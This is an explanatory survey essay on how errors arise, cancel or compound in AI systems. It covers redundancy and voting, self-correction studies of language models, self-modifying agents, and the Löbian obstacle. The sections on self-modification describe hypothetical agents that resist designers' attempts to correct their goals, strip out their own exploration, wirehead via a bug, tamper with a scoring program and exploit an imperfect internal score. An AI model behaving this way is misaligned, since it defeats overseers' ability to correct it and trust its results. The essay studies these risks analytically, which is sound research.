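Suppose one swan in 10,000 is black and an agent sees 10,000 swans chosen at random. The chance that all of them are white is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%. If the agent then concludes that all swans are white, it is wrong, and more thought about the same swans won't help. It would have to see about 30,000 swans to reduce the chance of seeing no black ones to 5%. Alternatively, after seeing 10,000 white swans, it could make the weaker claim that fewer than 3 in 10,000 are black, using a method that is wrong at most about one time in twenty.

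These figures assume that the agent sees swans at random. If it sees only European ones, it may not learn that many Australian swans are black, even after ten million observations. More data reduces errors due to chance, but not errors due to how the agent collects it.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Repetition works in much the same way. Suppose three copies of a program each fail 1% of the time, independently, and the system adopts the answer that at least two of them give. The system fails only if two or three copies fail, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. With five copies, it is about 0.001%. But voting helps only if each copy is usually right. If each of three copies fails 60% of the time, the majority fails about 65% of the time.

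Something has to count the votes, and the counter can fail too. The mathematician John von Neumann took up this problem in the 1950s, when he asked how to build a reliable machine entirely from unreliable parts. Suppose each counter gives the wrong output with probability ε, and each of its three inputs is wrong with probability p, independently. Its output is then wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³).

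Suppose a counter outputs the majority of three inputs, each independently wrong 10% of the time, and the counter itself errs 1% of the time. Its output is then wrong 3.7% of the time. If three such outputs are fed into another counter, the result is wrong 1.4% of the time, and after a few more rounds the rate settles just above 1%. Errors therefore do not build up, however long the calculation. But if each counter errs more than one sixth of the time, each round adds more errors than it removes, until the output is no better than a coin toss.

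To get below the counter's own error rate, von Neumann used a bundle of wires for each signal and took the value most of them carried. The chance that most of the wires are wrong at once falls exponentially with the number of wires.

The essay *Increasingly bizarre typos?* concludes that an AI that designs itself could make practically no errors whenever it wished, because once its parts are reliable enough, a moderate amount of extra machinery can remove nearly all the remaining errors. The essay notes that this requires a definition of an error, which is easy to give for a transistor but much harder for a judgement. It argues that the method should work wherever recognising a mistake is easier than avoiding it.

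### Mistakes that every copy makes

Von Neumann's parts make errors of functioning independently, as when a stray charge flips a digit in one of them. But errors of conclusion are often shared. If three copies of a program contain the same bug and receive the same input, they all give the same wrong answer, so a vote among them doesn't catch the error.

Even a small shared flaw limits how much extra copies can help. Suppose each copy still fails 1% of the time, but one fifth of those failures come from a flaw that affects all the copies at once. The majority of three then fails about 0.22% of the time, about seven times as often as with independent failures. Adding more copies cannot bring the rate below 0.2%.

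Language models show the same pattern. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested GPT-3.5 on school mathematics problems. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time, and the most common of nine answers was right 88.2% of the time. If each answer had a 23.3% chance of being wrong on every problem, independently of the others, a majority of nine would have been wrong less than 4% of the time instead of 11.8%. The model evidently gets some problems wrong almost every time.

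Huang and colleagues also let copies of the model read and criticise each other's answers. This debate reached 83.0% with nine responses in total, which was lower than the score from counting votes among nine responses.

### Random and systematic error in language models

Asking a model the same question many times shows how much of its error a vote could remove. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this with Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, taking at least 30 samples per question. They divided the error into two parts:

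Error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its individual answers scatter around that average. The study calls the share of total error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes are entirely random.

Suppose the right answer is A, and a model answers A in 18 of 30 samples and B in the other 12. On the Brier score, one of the measures in the study, its error is 0.80, with 0.32 from bias and 0.48 from variance. Its incoherence, the share of the error that comes from variance, is 0.6. A majority vote over enough samples will almost always pick A. If the model instead answers A in only 6 samples, its error is 1.60, with 1.28 from bias and 0.32 from variance, and its incoherence is 0.2. A majority vote is then less accurate than a single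 sample, because B nearly always wins.

Hägele and colleagues tested averaging on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and the bias stayed the same. In the first example above, averaging 32 answers would reduce the variance from 0.48 to 0.015 and leave the bias at 0.32.

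Their most consistent finding was that errors became more random as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for science questions, software repairs and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers compared the shorter half of the answers to each question with the longer half. The longer answers were about as accurate, but their errors were more random.

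The effect of size was less clear. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones were less incoherent on easy questions and tended to be more incoherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which means they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

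Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that "incoherence" does not have its ordinary meaning here, since a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent. In the discussion that followed, the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and that they had overstated some implications, especially for superintelligent systems, but they defended the main results.

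Incoherence is also a ratio, so it can rise while a model makes fewer errors of both kinds. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests a different explanation for the effect of long reasoning. A short argument may be able to support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can make almost any answer look plausible. The scatter would then come from the questions, not the models. The study doesn't rule this out, but the finding about averaging doesn't depend on whether this explanation is right.

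Averaging has practical limits too. If an agent has already deleted a database, a vote by 31 other copies can't restore it. Mixing different models may help less than hoped, since Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that the errors of larger and more capable models are becoming more alike.

### Noticing that something is wrong

If an agent notices a mistake that it can't outvote, it may still be able to correct it. *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (Anderson and Perlis, 2005) explains how the metacognitive loop, a repair procedure mentioned earlier, does this. The agent *notices* that something differs from what it expected, *assesses* the problem, and *guides* a solution into place. The solution may be as simple as recalibrating a sensor or as complex as learning a new behaviour.

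One of their examples is a self-driving vehicle that kept trying to drive through a fence it couldn't detect, during a race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. If it had expected to move forward and checked whether it was doing so, it could at least have stopped and tried something else. In another example, a satellite received a command to turn away from Earth but no command to turn back, and nobody could reach it after it turned. A satellite that expected regular messages from Earth might have treated the silence as a sign of trouble and turned back. Neither machine would have needed to identify the exact fault.

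Anderson and Perlis implement the loop with a logic in which every inference takes one time step and the agent keeps a record of its conclusions. If the record contains both P and not-P at one step, a rule adds a note of the conflict at the next, and the agent can start a repair. The agent detects a contradiction only after it has derived both sides. It doesn't search for contradictions in advance, because no program can find all of them in a sufficiently expressive language.

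They report that adding the loop improved several kinds of system, including robot navigators and programs that learn by trial and error. The loop's weakness is that it begins with a violated expectation. The vehicle could check whether it was moving, but an agent that has added up a column of figures wrongly may only be able to check the total using the same reasoning that produced the mistake.

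### Whether language models can correct themselves

In *intrinsic self-correction*, a model reviews and revises its answer without any outside information about whether it is right. This is risky because the review can make right answers wrong as well as correct wrong ones. If a model is right in a share a of cases, and its review corrects a share r of its wrong answers and makes a share d of its right ones wrong, its accuracy changes by (1 − a)r − ad. A model that is right 95% of the time gains only if r is more than 19 times d. If it corrects half of its mistakes, it gains accuracy only if it makes fewer than about 1 in 38 of its right answers wrong.

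The models that Huang and colleagues tested in 2023 did not meet this condition. On a sample of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 was right 95.5% of the time at first, 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. Some earlier researchers had reported gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop the review. With that help, GPT-4 reached 97.5%, because it could not change an answer that was already right.

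Another apparent success of self-correction came from a poor first prompt. On a task that required writing a text containing given concepts, "Self-Refine" had reported that its method raised the score from 44.0% to 67.0%. Huang and colleagues stated the requirement more clearly in the first prompt and got 81.8% on the first attempt. Self-correction then reduced this to 75.1%.

Ryo Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the research on self-correction in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024). They found no convincing case of a model correcting itself on general tasks through prompting alone. Self-correction could work with reliable outside feedback, with large-scale training for the purpose, or on tasks that suited it.

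Newer reasoning models check their work without being asked, but the checks often change little. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that more than 90% of these reflections confirmed the answer the model already had, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that the checks DeepSeek-R1 made after answering corrected only five failed answers, all by fixing the format. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) attributes almost all of the apparent gain or loss from self-correction in small and medium-sized models to whether the scoring software could read the answer.

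A model may fail to correct a mistake because it lacks the knowledge or because it doesn't use knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) distinguished between these causes by placing the same error, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Across 14 models not trained for extended reasoning, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own answer. Adding "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of this gap, so the models evidently could have corrected many of the errors they left in place.

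Tsui traces this to the training data. Most examples in ordinary training sets contain no words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "However", while typical examples in two sets written by reasoning models contain 30 and 170. But planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. When Tsui showed models their own real mistakes as if someone else had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

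The mistakes a better model still makes may also be harder to find. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate of three models corrected the smallest share of its errors, 17%. It made only 30 errors and corrected about five, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

Self-correction works much better when the model can easily check its answer. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to find true or false values for the variables in a logical formula that would make it true. Finding these values can be very hard, but checking them takes only one pass through the formula. The models removed about 66% of their errors on average when they reviewed their answers, and no model changed more than 2.1% of answers from right to wrong. On other reasoning and knowledge questions, the gains were smaller and models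 changed up to 13.25% of answers from right to wrong. In a word game with no single right answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first idea about 99% of the time and scored worse.

The most recent models are better at this, though not uniformly. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen of them on problems in designing the computer systems that run language models. Each model chose one of four designs with the help of a simulator in which the researchers had planted a flaw. In half of the problems, the flaw made the simulator recommend the wrong design, and in the rest it distorted the simulator's figures but left the recommendation correct. The model then reviewed its choice without being told whether it was right.

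Across all thirteen models, review changed 179 wrong choices to right ones and 50 right choices to wrong ones. The table compares two of these models with Claude Haiku 4.5 in the earlier study. The percentages are rounded and are based on all the problems in each set.

| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong made right | Right made wrong | Right after review | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
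| Claude Haiku 4.5, logical formulas | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0% | 93.6% | Stav and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% | 12.8% | 13.3% | 34.5% | Stav and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, system design | 51.1% | 9.8% | 8.6% | 52.3% | Hwang and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra, system design | 87.9% | 8.0% | 0.6% | 95.4% | Hwang and colleagues |

GPT-6 Astra's gains all came from problems where it had at first rejected a good recommendation. GPT-5.6 Terra rejected more of the simulator's recommendations overall, and the additional rejections included nearly as many good recommendations as bad ones.

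The design problems test more than self-correction. The request for a review directed the models' attention to possible flaws in the simulator, and the models could open files they had skipped the first time. Hwang and colleagues did not compare the review with a fresh second attempt, so some of the improvement may come from more work. About a quarter of the responses that correctly identified the simulator's flaw still ended with the wrong design, because the model also had to work out whether the flaw mattered for the design choice.

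## How errors grow when an agent can rewrite itself

An agent that makes a bad change to its own code may also choose later changes badly. The danger depends on how well the agent chooses, and there is none if it always chooses perfectly.

### The perfectly rational case

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved that the option to self-modify is harmless to a perfectly rational agent that foresees the effects of each change and judges them by its current values. Their proof formalizes Steve Omohundro's argument that an intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions pursue them too.

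In their model, the agent does two things at each step. It acts in the world, and it picks the policy, or rule for choosing, that will make its next choice. Keeping the current policy is always an option. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent values a possible future at

u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

The discount factor γ is less than 1, so later utility counts for less. If γ is 0.99, the best possible future is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

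Suppose an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It finds a bug that would let it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. What it does next depends on how it evaluates the change:

- A *hedonistic* agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then. It exploits the bug and stops caring about chess.
- An *ignorant* agent judges by its current utility function but assumes that its present policy will go on making its choices whatever it changes. It is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself by accident.
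- A *realistic* agent also judges by its current utility function, but it correctly predicts which policy will make its later choices. It leaves the bug alone, because a successor that is content with any result would win fewer games.

The theorem covers the realistic agent. If its first policy is optimal, it won't adopt a successor that would choose worse in some situation that might arise, because that would lower its expected utility. The successor is therefore optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to every later successor.

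This requires the agent to know exactly how each action will change it. Its utility function and beliefs about the world must also be *modification-independent*, meaning they don't depend directly on whether the agent has modified itself. Even then, the theorem doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins, because this changes what the agent observes rather than the agent itself.

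### Four kinds of imperfection

Since real agents aren't perfectly rational, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the same model and allowed the agent to fall short in four ways:

- It doesn't always choose the best action. The expected value of its choice may be up to ε below the best available.
- Its values are slightly wrong. Its utility function differs from the correct one by up to ε at each step.
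- Its model of the world is slightly wrong. The probability it gives to any event at the next step is off by up to ε.
- It is too impatient. Its discount factor is lower than the correct one.

Misalignment at step t is measured here as the value the agent will lose from then on, compared with the best it could still do. This loss isn't discounted for the steps that have already passed.

Only the first imperfection can make the loss grow. Suppose the agent's choices lead to a successor that will lose an amount δ from step t onwards. At the first step, this loss is still t − 1 steps away, so it counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ. The agent's choices may be up to ε worse than the best, so all we know is that γᵗ⁻¹δ is at most ε. Since nobody can lose more than there is to lose,

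δ ≤ min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and an ε of 1, the agent's error starts at no more than 1% of the maximum value. The agent may be losing 2.7% of the maximum after 100 steps, about 20% after 300, and all of it after 459. If γ is 0.9 and the error again starts at 1%, the agent may lose everything after only 44 steps. This is because an agent that discounts the future more heavily can overlook disasters that are closer in time.

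Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this limit. At every step it can take an action worth 1 or an action worth 0. It takes the good action for 459 steps, adopting a new policy each time, and then takes the bad one forever. The eventual loss, discounted to the start, is just under 1, which is within the permitted error, but from step 460 onward the agent earns nothing.

Agents with the other three imperfections choose perfectly by their own standards, so they never adopt a successor that does worse by those standards. At step 1,000 they have the same faulty values, beliefs or discount factor as at step 1. The table gives the bounds for γ = 0.99.

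| Imperfection | Most the agent can lose from step t onwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choices | min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)) | ε = 1: from 1 at the first step to 100 at step 460 |
| Wrong values | 2ε/(1 − γ) | ε = 0.01: 2 out of 100 |
| Wrong model of the world | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | ε = 0.01: 99.5 out of 100 |
| Wrong discounting, where the correct factor is γ* | about (2γ*ᵏ − 1)/(1 − γ*), where γᵏ = ½ | γ* = 0.999: about 867 out of 1,000 |

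A loss can be enormous even if it doesn't grow. An agent with slightly wrong values might rate two actions at 0.99 when one is worth 1 and the other 0.98, and so lose 0.02 at every step by choosing the worse one. A 1% error in the agent's model of the world can do far more harm because it compounds within each forecast, so a prediction of the next 100 steps may be wrong with a probability of up to 63%. The bound of 99.5 may be twice the true worst case, but half of it would still be a severe loss. The impatient agent gives as much weight to the first 69 steps as to all later ones combined, and may sacrifice nearly the whole future for them.

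The contrast between the first imperfection and the rest also depends on how Tětek and colleagues define their agents. They assume that an agent that can't modify itself stays within ε of the best choice in every situation, which excludes a fixed program that does well for 459 steps and then badly forever. The self-modifying agent has to meet this standard only at the start. If each successor met it too, the loss would never exceed ε. The result therefore shows that a guarantee about an agent's first version doesn't extend to later ones, not that self-modification causes decline.

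The analysis also describes the worst case, in which the agent can change anything about itself at any time and nobody corrects it. The growing loss matters if designers discounted the future only to make planning manageable, which Tětek and colleagues think likely. It doesn't matter to someone who cares as little about the distant future as the agent does.

In this model, knowing the size of its own errors doesn't necessarily help an agent rewrite itself more carefully, because its reasoning about its errors is subject to the same errors. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether this knowledge would help an agent that could reason about its own limits more accurately than about the rest of the world.

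### A small risk taken many times

We can estimate what happens in less extreme cases by giving each change a probability of going wrong. A bad change doesn't always look like a failure. *SAHOO* (2026) gives the example of a system that becomes 10% better at writing code but 15% less truthful.

If each change has a 1% chance of being bad, independently of the others, the chance that 100 changes all go well is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. For 1,000 changes, it is about 1 in 23,000. More generally, if each change has a small risk p, the chance that n changes all go well is about e⁻ᵖⁿ. So if an agent makes ten times as many changes, each change must be a tenth as risky for the agent to be equally safe overall.

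In *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed the researcher Benja Fallenstein, who wanted an AI to keep its goals through billions of rewrites. She said a risk below one in 100 billion at each rewrite would be enough for a 99% chance of success. At one in 100 billion, a billion independent rewrites would all succeed about 99% of the time.

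The result can be very different if the risks aren't independent. Suppose an agent checks 100 changes with the same test program. There is a 1% chance that the program is faulty, in which case every change goes wrong. Otherwise none does. Each change still has a 1% risk, but there is a 99% chance that all 100 go well. Now suppose an agent replaces its 100 modules one at a time, and exactly one contains something it can't replace, but it doesn't know which. Each change again has a 1% risk, but the chance that all 100 go well is zero.

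The risk can also rise or fall as the agent changes. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) describes an agent that trains itself to raise an internal score, which only partly matches its true performance. The match gets worse as the agent learns to exploit the differences between the two, and under the paper's assumptions this happens faster the more aggressively the agent updates itself. Once the match falls below a certain level, further updates do more harm than good on average. The agent then needs a better standard from outside, such as new human data or a stronger checker. This is a rough model rather than a measured law, but it shows how early changes can make later ones riskier.

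If the agent instead becomes more careful with each change, so that the risks are 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on, the total risk stays below about 1.1% however many changes it makes. A designer who sets a limit on total risk in advance has to divide that limit among the changes in a similar way.

Jacob Steinhardt proposed a more flexible method, which Muehlhauser raised with Fallenstein. It uses a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its present one. Suppose we could score an agent from 0 to 1, where 0 means permanent ruin, and the agent changed itself only when the change wouldn't lower its expected score. If it started at 0.99, its expected score would still be at least 0.99 after a billion changes. Since the score can't exceed 1, the chance of ruin would be at most 1%.

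Such an agent could accept a change that had a 99% chance of raising its score from 0.99 to 1 and a 1% chance of ruining it. Once it reached 1, it would have to refuse every further risk, because no gain could make up for it. But the agent has to estimate how each change will affect its score, and these estimates may be wrong. Fallenstein replied that the method allows slightly larger risks in some circumstances, but that the agent would still need extreme confidence in most of its rewrites.

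### Errors that repair themselves and errors that don't

In the calculation for independent risks, a bad change is permanent. If each change again has a 1% chance of introducing a fault, but a faulty agent has a 20% chance of removing the fault at its next change, the probability that the agent is faulty levels off at about 0.01/(0.01 + 0.20), or 5%. Without repair, the agent is almost certain to be faulty after 1,000 changes.

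We can expect an AI that keeps improving itself to fix some of its faults without anyone telling it to. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, gives the examples of an AI that has trouble understanding general relativity, can't beat a human at poker, or crashes when it sees a picture of a dolphin. We can't expect the same if the fault is that the AI wants paperclips instead of human flourishing.

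An AI that wrongly believes a bridge will hold may see it collapse and correct the belief. But if the AI has a mistaken goal, it uses that goal to judge later changes to itself, so a change that would correct the goal looks like a mistake. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he would foresee the killings and doesn't want them to happen. A paperclip maximizer would likewise refuse a pill that would make it care about people, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

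The theorem about realistic agents therefore has unwelcome consequences. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the designers specified the original utility function wrongly, the agent will resist their attempts to change it. An agent meant to learn its values gradually may also modify itself to stop learning, because it judges the future by its current values.

Yudkowsky extends the point to an agent's decision method and to its prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence. Some priors would lead an agent to hand over its money to anyone who promised a large enough reward, however implausible the promise. By default, such an agent would build successors with the same prior.

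Mistakes in ordinary beliefs can also become permanent, because an agent can correct them only if it collects the relevant evidence. An agent that wrongly believes there is a fire behind a door may never open the door and find out. To avoid this, designers often make agents occasionally try unfamiliar actions. But exploring typically lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may remove this behavior from its own code, as Everitt and colleagues note.

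Random errors can also push an agent towards states that it won't leave. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* (2015) considers an agent that revises its values until they are consistent and it no longer wants to change them. Suppose it is trying to balance preserving human cultures against individual freedom, and an error leads it to drop one of the two. The conflict disappears, so the agent has less reason to keep revising, and nothing in its remaining values is likely to bring back the one it lost. Unlike in von Neumann's machine, where each round of voting removed errors from earlier rounds, an error here can end the revision that might have removed it.

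The post suggests that designers could reduce errors in the process, settle most of the values beforehand, keep the agent close to its starting point, or learn to recognise and avoid bad end points. In a reply to Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano preferred to build an AI that defers to human judgement, or to what people would judge after reflection. This AI would treat its prior and its decision-making method as provisional and replace them with ones that people endorsed. Many errors would then be correctable, but only as long as the deference survived every rewrite.

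### Whether changes must be right the first time

If some errors are permanent, an agent can't learn to avoid them by making them. Fallenstein argued in 2013 that a self-improving AI would therefore need something like formal proof, at least for changes that could affect its goals. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI that improves itself far beyond human ability will go through a vast number of rewrites.
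2. For its goals to survive, the risk must be extremely small at nearly every rewrite.
3. Experiments can't show that the risk is so small, because what matters is how the AI will behave when it is far more capable, in situations that nobody can yet simulate.
4. Computer-checked proof is the only known way to become extremely confident of something without observing many examples.

Experiments would be inadequate even if the future resembled the tests. To be 95% confident that a risk is below one in 100 billion, an agent would need about 300 billion independent trials without a failure.

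Careful thought without proof has a different weakness, because the agent can't allow for cases it has overlooked. Suppose a plan has 50 parts that must all work, and the agent is 99.9% sure of each. It will expect the plan to succeed about 95% of the time. But if it has overlooked something in three parts, and each of those has only a 70% chance of working, the plan will succeed about 33% of the time.

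Proofs also change how the risks combine. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 post introducing research by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, sets the goal that no self-modification should add a significant independent risk of catastrophe. If the axioms are true, everything the agent correctly proves from them is true, so a billion proofs are hardly riskier than one. The remaining risk is mostly that the axioms are false, a fault that all the proofs would share, as with the faulty test program.

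In Fallenstein's account, an AI would prove how its code behaves on an ideal computer, not that its actions would turn out well in the real world. It would then use error correction and probabilities to deal with real hardware. It could also use ordinary experience to judge changes to parts such as its image processing, where it could recover from a mistake. She thought experience was unsuitable for judging changes to the code that checks whether future rewrites keep the same goals.

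One objection is that people change throughout their lives without any proofs. Muehlhauser answered that people's values do change, and that people modify themselves very little. His brain kept the same basic learning mechanism when he went from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism. Fallenstein added that human values vary little compared with what a new mental architecture might produce. People become or stop being environmentalists, but they don't come to believe that morality requires all everyday tools to be triangular.

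The more serious reply is that an agent can make small changes, test them and reverse them. It can run a modified copy of itself in isolation, compare it with the original on many tasks, and keep the old version in case of trouble. Bugs in learning systems often make them somewhat worse at their task without giving them a new one, so a competent agent could notice the decline and undo the change. If people keep supervising and correcting the agent, nobody has to foresee the effects of a billion rewrites.

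Testing helps a great deal. If 1% of proposed changes are bad and tests catch 99% of these, the risk at each change falls to about 0.01%. The chance that 100 changes are all good rises from 37% to 99%. But over 10,000 changes, the chance is only 37%, unless the tests improve or the agent can repair the errors they miss.

Much therefore depends on which mistakes the tests miss. A change that makes the agent slower will show up quickly, but one that affects its goals only in situations it hasn't yet met may not. A stored copy of the old version is useful only if someone sees a reason to restore it. Changes to the testing procedure are especially risky because later changes will be tested with the new procedure. Making only small changes doesn't solve this either, since each version may pass a comparison with the one before it while the agent becomes very different from the original.

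The argument for proof is weaker if there are few changes. A laboratory that makes 20 major changes, and has people review each one, takes 20 risks rather than a billion. But if each change has a 1% chance of failure, the chance that all 20 go well is only 82%, which is poor if a single failure would be permanent.

Proof has practical limits too. Muehlhauser objected that formal verification scales badly and takes many hours of human labour, particularly to specify what a complicated system should do. Fallenstein answered that an AI wouldn't tire of the work and could design itself so that its reasons for trusting its code were easy to turn into proofs. That might make the proofs easier to produce, but it wouldn't ensure that the AI proved the right thing. If its goals were wrong to begin with, proving that its successor will keep them would only make the error more likely to persist.

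## Whether an agent can prove that its successor reasons correctly

The case for proof assumes that an agent can prove what it needs to know about its successor. But an agent that relies on proof alone can't prove that a successor with exactly the same standards of proof will reach only true conclusions.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. One part of the initial program deals with the world, perhaps badly, using any ordinary learning method. The other part searches for proofs, starting from axioms about:

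- what each instruction does to the computer's memory;
- the text of the initial program, including the proof searcher;
- how the environment may respond to the machine's outputs;
- the rewards the machine receives and the costs of its actions;
- its utility function, which is typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.

The searcher tries out small programs that write proofs. It doubles the total time in each round and can give shorter programs a larger share. It is looking for a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

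utility of switching to the new program now > utility of carrying on unchanged

When the machine finds a proof that a new program would be an improvement, it runs that program, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher. The machine skips any improvement whose value it can't prove.

Comparing each rewrite with carrying on unchanged keeps the machine from taking a small gain that would rule out a larger one. Suppose one rewrite would raise expected utility from 100 to 110, but by waiting an hour the machine would find another that raises it to 150, which it would miss if it made the first. Carrying on unchanged is then worth about 150, so the target theorem for the first rewrite is false. Schmidhuber therefore calls any rewrite that passes this test "globally optimal", relative to the utility function, the axioms and the original method of search.

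His theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but it needs them to be true. A machine with consistent but false axioms about its environment could prove that a disastrous rewrite was the best one available.

Some target theorems have short proofs. Schmidhuber imagines an initial program with a long set-up phase, in an environment where repeatedly pressing a lever earns the most reward. The machine can easily prove that it should abandon the set-up and start pressing, because it only has to determine which option has the higher utility, without calculating the utility of either. He suggests that it might just as easily prove that doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher is worth the brief time the change takes.

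A faster searcher is useful because it will find more rewrites that it can prove are good. To conclude that these rewrites will be good, the machine has to assume that whatever it proves is true, and Löb's theorem prevents it from proving that. A comment on the forum post *AI reflection problem* points out that the design avoids some of this difficulty by comparing the new program with the old one. If both would act on the same proofs, a fault in the axioms counts equally against both. But this doesn't help with proofs that only the faster program would reach. Oddly, the comparison may also leave the machine willing to turn itself into a program that it wouldn't build separately as its replacement.

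### Approving a design without predicting its moves

An agent that builds a more capable successor can't check all the successor's decisions in advance. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, and they concluded from this that it would try to win and be good at it.

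Vingean reflection, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about a mind whose exact actions one can't foresee. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises a paper on it by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. They argue that an agent has to think about smarter successors abstractly, since it would already be as smart as they are if it could predict their actions in detail. The usual theory of expected utility doesn't reflect this, because an ideal maximizer works out the consequences of every option, including everything its successor would do.

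An agent that merely keeps thinking is in the same position. A chess program that takes another minute over a move can't predict what it will compute in that minute, so it has to rely on that computation being aimed at winning.

Any theory of trustworthy successors has to allow for Vingean reflection, but meeting that requirement doesn't establish that a successor can be trusted. Deep Blue's programmers were satisfied with good reasons to trust their program. An agent that accepts only proof has to turn such reasons into a theorem, such as "whatever my successor does, it will have proved that this serves the goal, so it will serve the goal".

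### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 why this theorem is out of reach, and called the difficulty the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an agent has the goal of keeping a reactor from overheating. It reasons in a formal system S that includes ordinary arithmetic, and it performs an action only after proving in S that the action achieves the goal. It is considering whether to activate a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. It reasons as follows:

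1. I may activate the successor only if I can prove that doing so achieves the goal.
2. I don't know which action the successor will choose, so my proof has to cover every action it might choose.
3. I have read its code. If it performs an action, it will have proved in S that the action achieves the goal.
4. If S proves that an action achieves the goal, then the action does achieve it. So I can activate the successor.

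The agent can't prove the first sentence of step 4 in general. By Löb's theorem, S can prove "if S proves that this action achieves the goal, then it does" only for actions that S already proves to achieve the goal. The agent would therefore need a direct proof that every action open to the successor achieves the goal, including opening the valves at random. So the agent leaves the successor switched off, even though the two are equally careful.

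The successor can be the agent's own later self, which will also act on proofs that the agent hasn't seen yet. The agent therefore can't prove in this way that it should keep itself running.

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes simpler cases. In one, a machine builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in S, and the assistant reports that it has proved the statement the machine needs. The machine can conclude that the statement is provable, but not that it is true, so it has to get the proof and check every line. In another, the machine has a short argument that it could prove the statement, but it can't act on that argument, and the proof itself would be astronomically long.

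A designer could fix both cases by letting the machine act on "this is provable in S" whenever it could act on the statement itself, but this rule doesn't cover every case. For each whole number n, the machine can show that S proves the statement "n does not encode a proof in S that 0 = 1". Either n doesn't encode such a proof, and a finite check confirms this, or it does, and then S is inconsistent and proves everything. But the machine can't go on to conclude that no number encodes such a proof, because that would prove that S is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

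### How trust shrinks with each generation

An agent can prove that a successor is sound if the successor uses a weaker system. Let S₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let S₁ add the assumption that whatever S₀ proves is true, let S₂ add the same assumption about S₁, and so on. An agent that uses S₃ can approve a successor that uses S₂, because S₃ assumes that whatever S₂ proves is true, which is what step 4 needs. That successor can approve one that uses S₁, which can approve one that uses S₀. The agent that uses S₀ can approve only a successor that uses a system weaker than ordinary arithmetic.

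Yudkowsky compared this dwindling strength to a telomere, the cap on a chromosome that gets shorter as cells divide. Designers can delay the decline by giving the first agent a stronger system. An agent that starts with S₁₀₀₀ can have 1,000 generations of successors before they are down to ordinary arithmetic. An agent that assumes the soundness of every system in the list can choose how many generations its successor will have, but the number must be finite.

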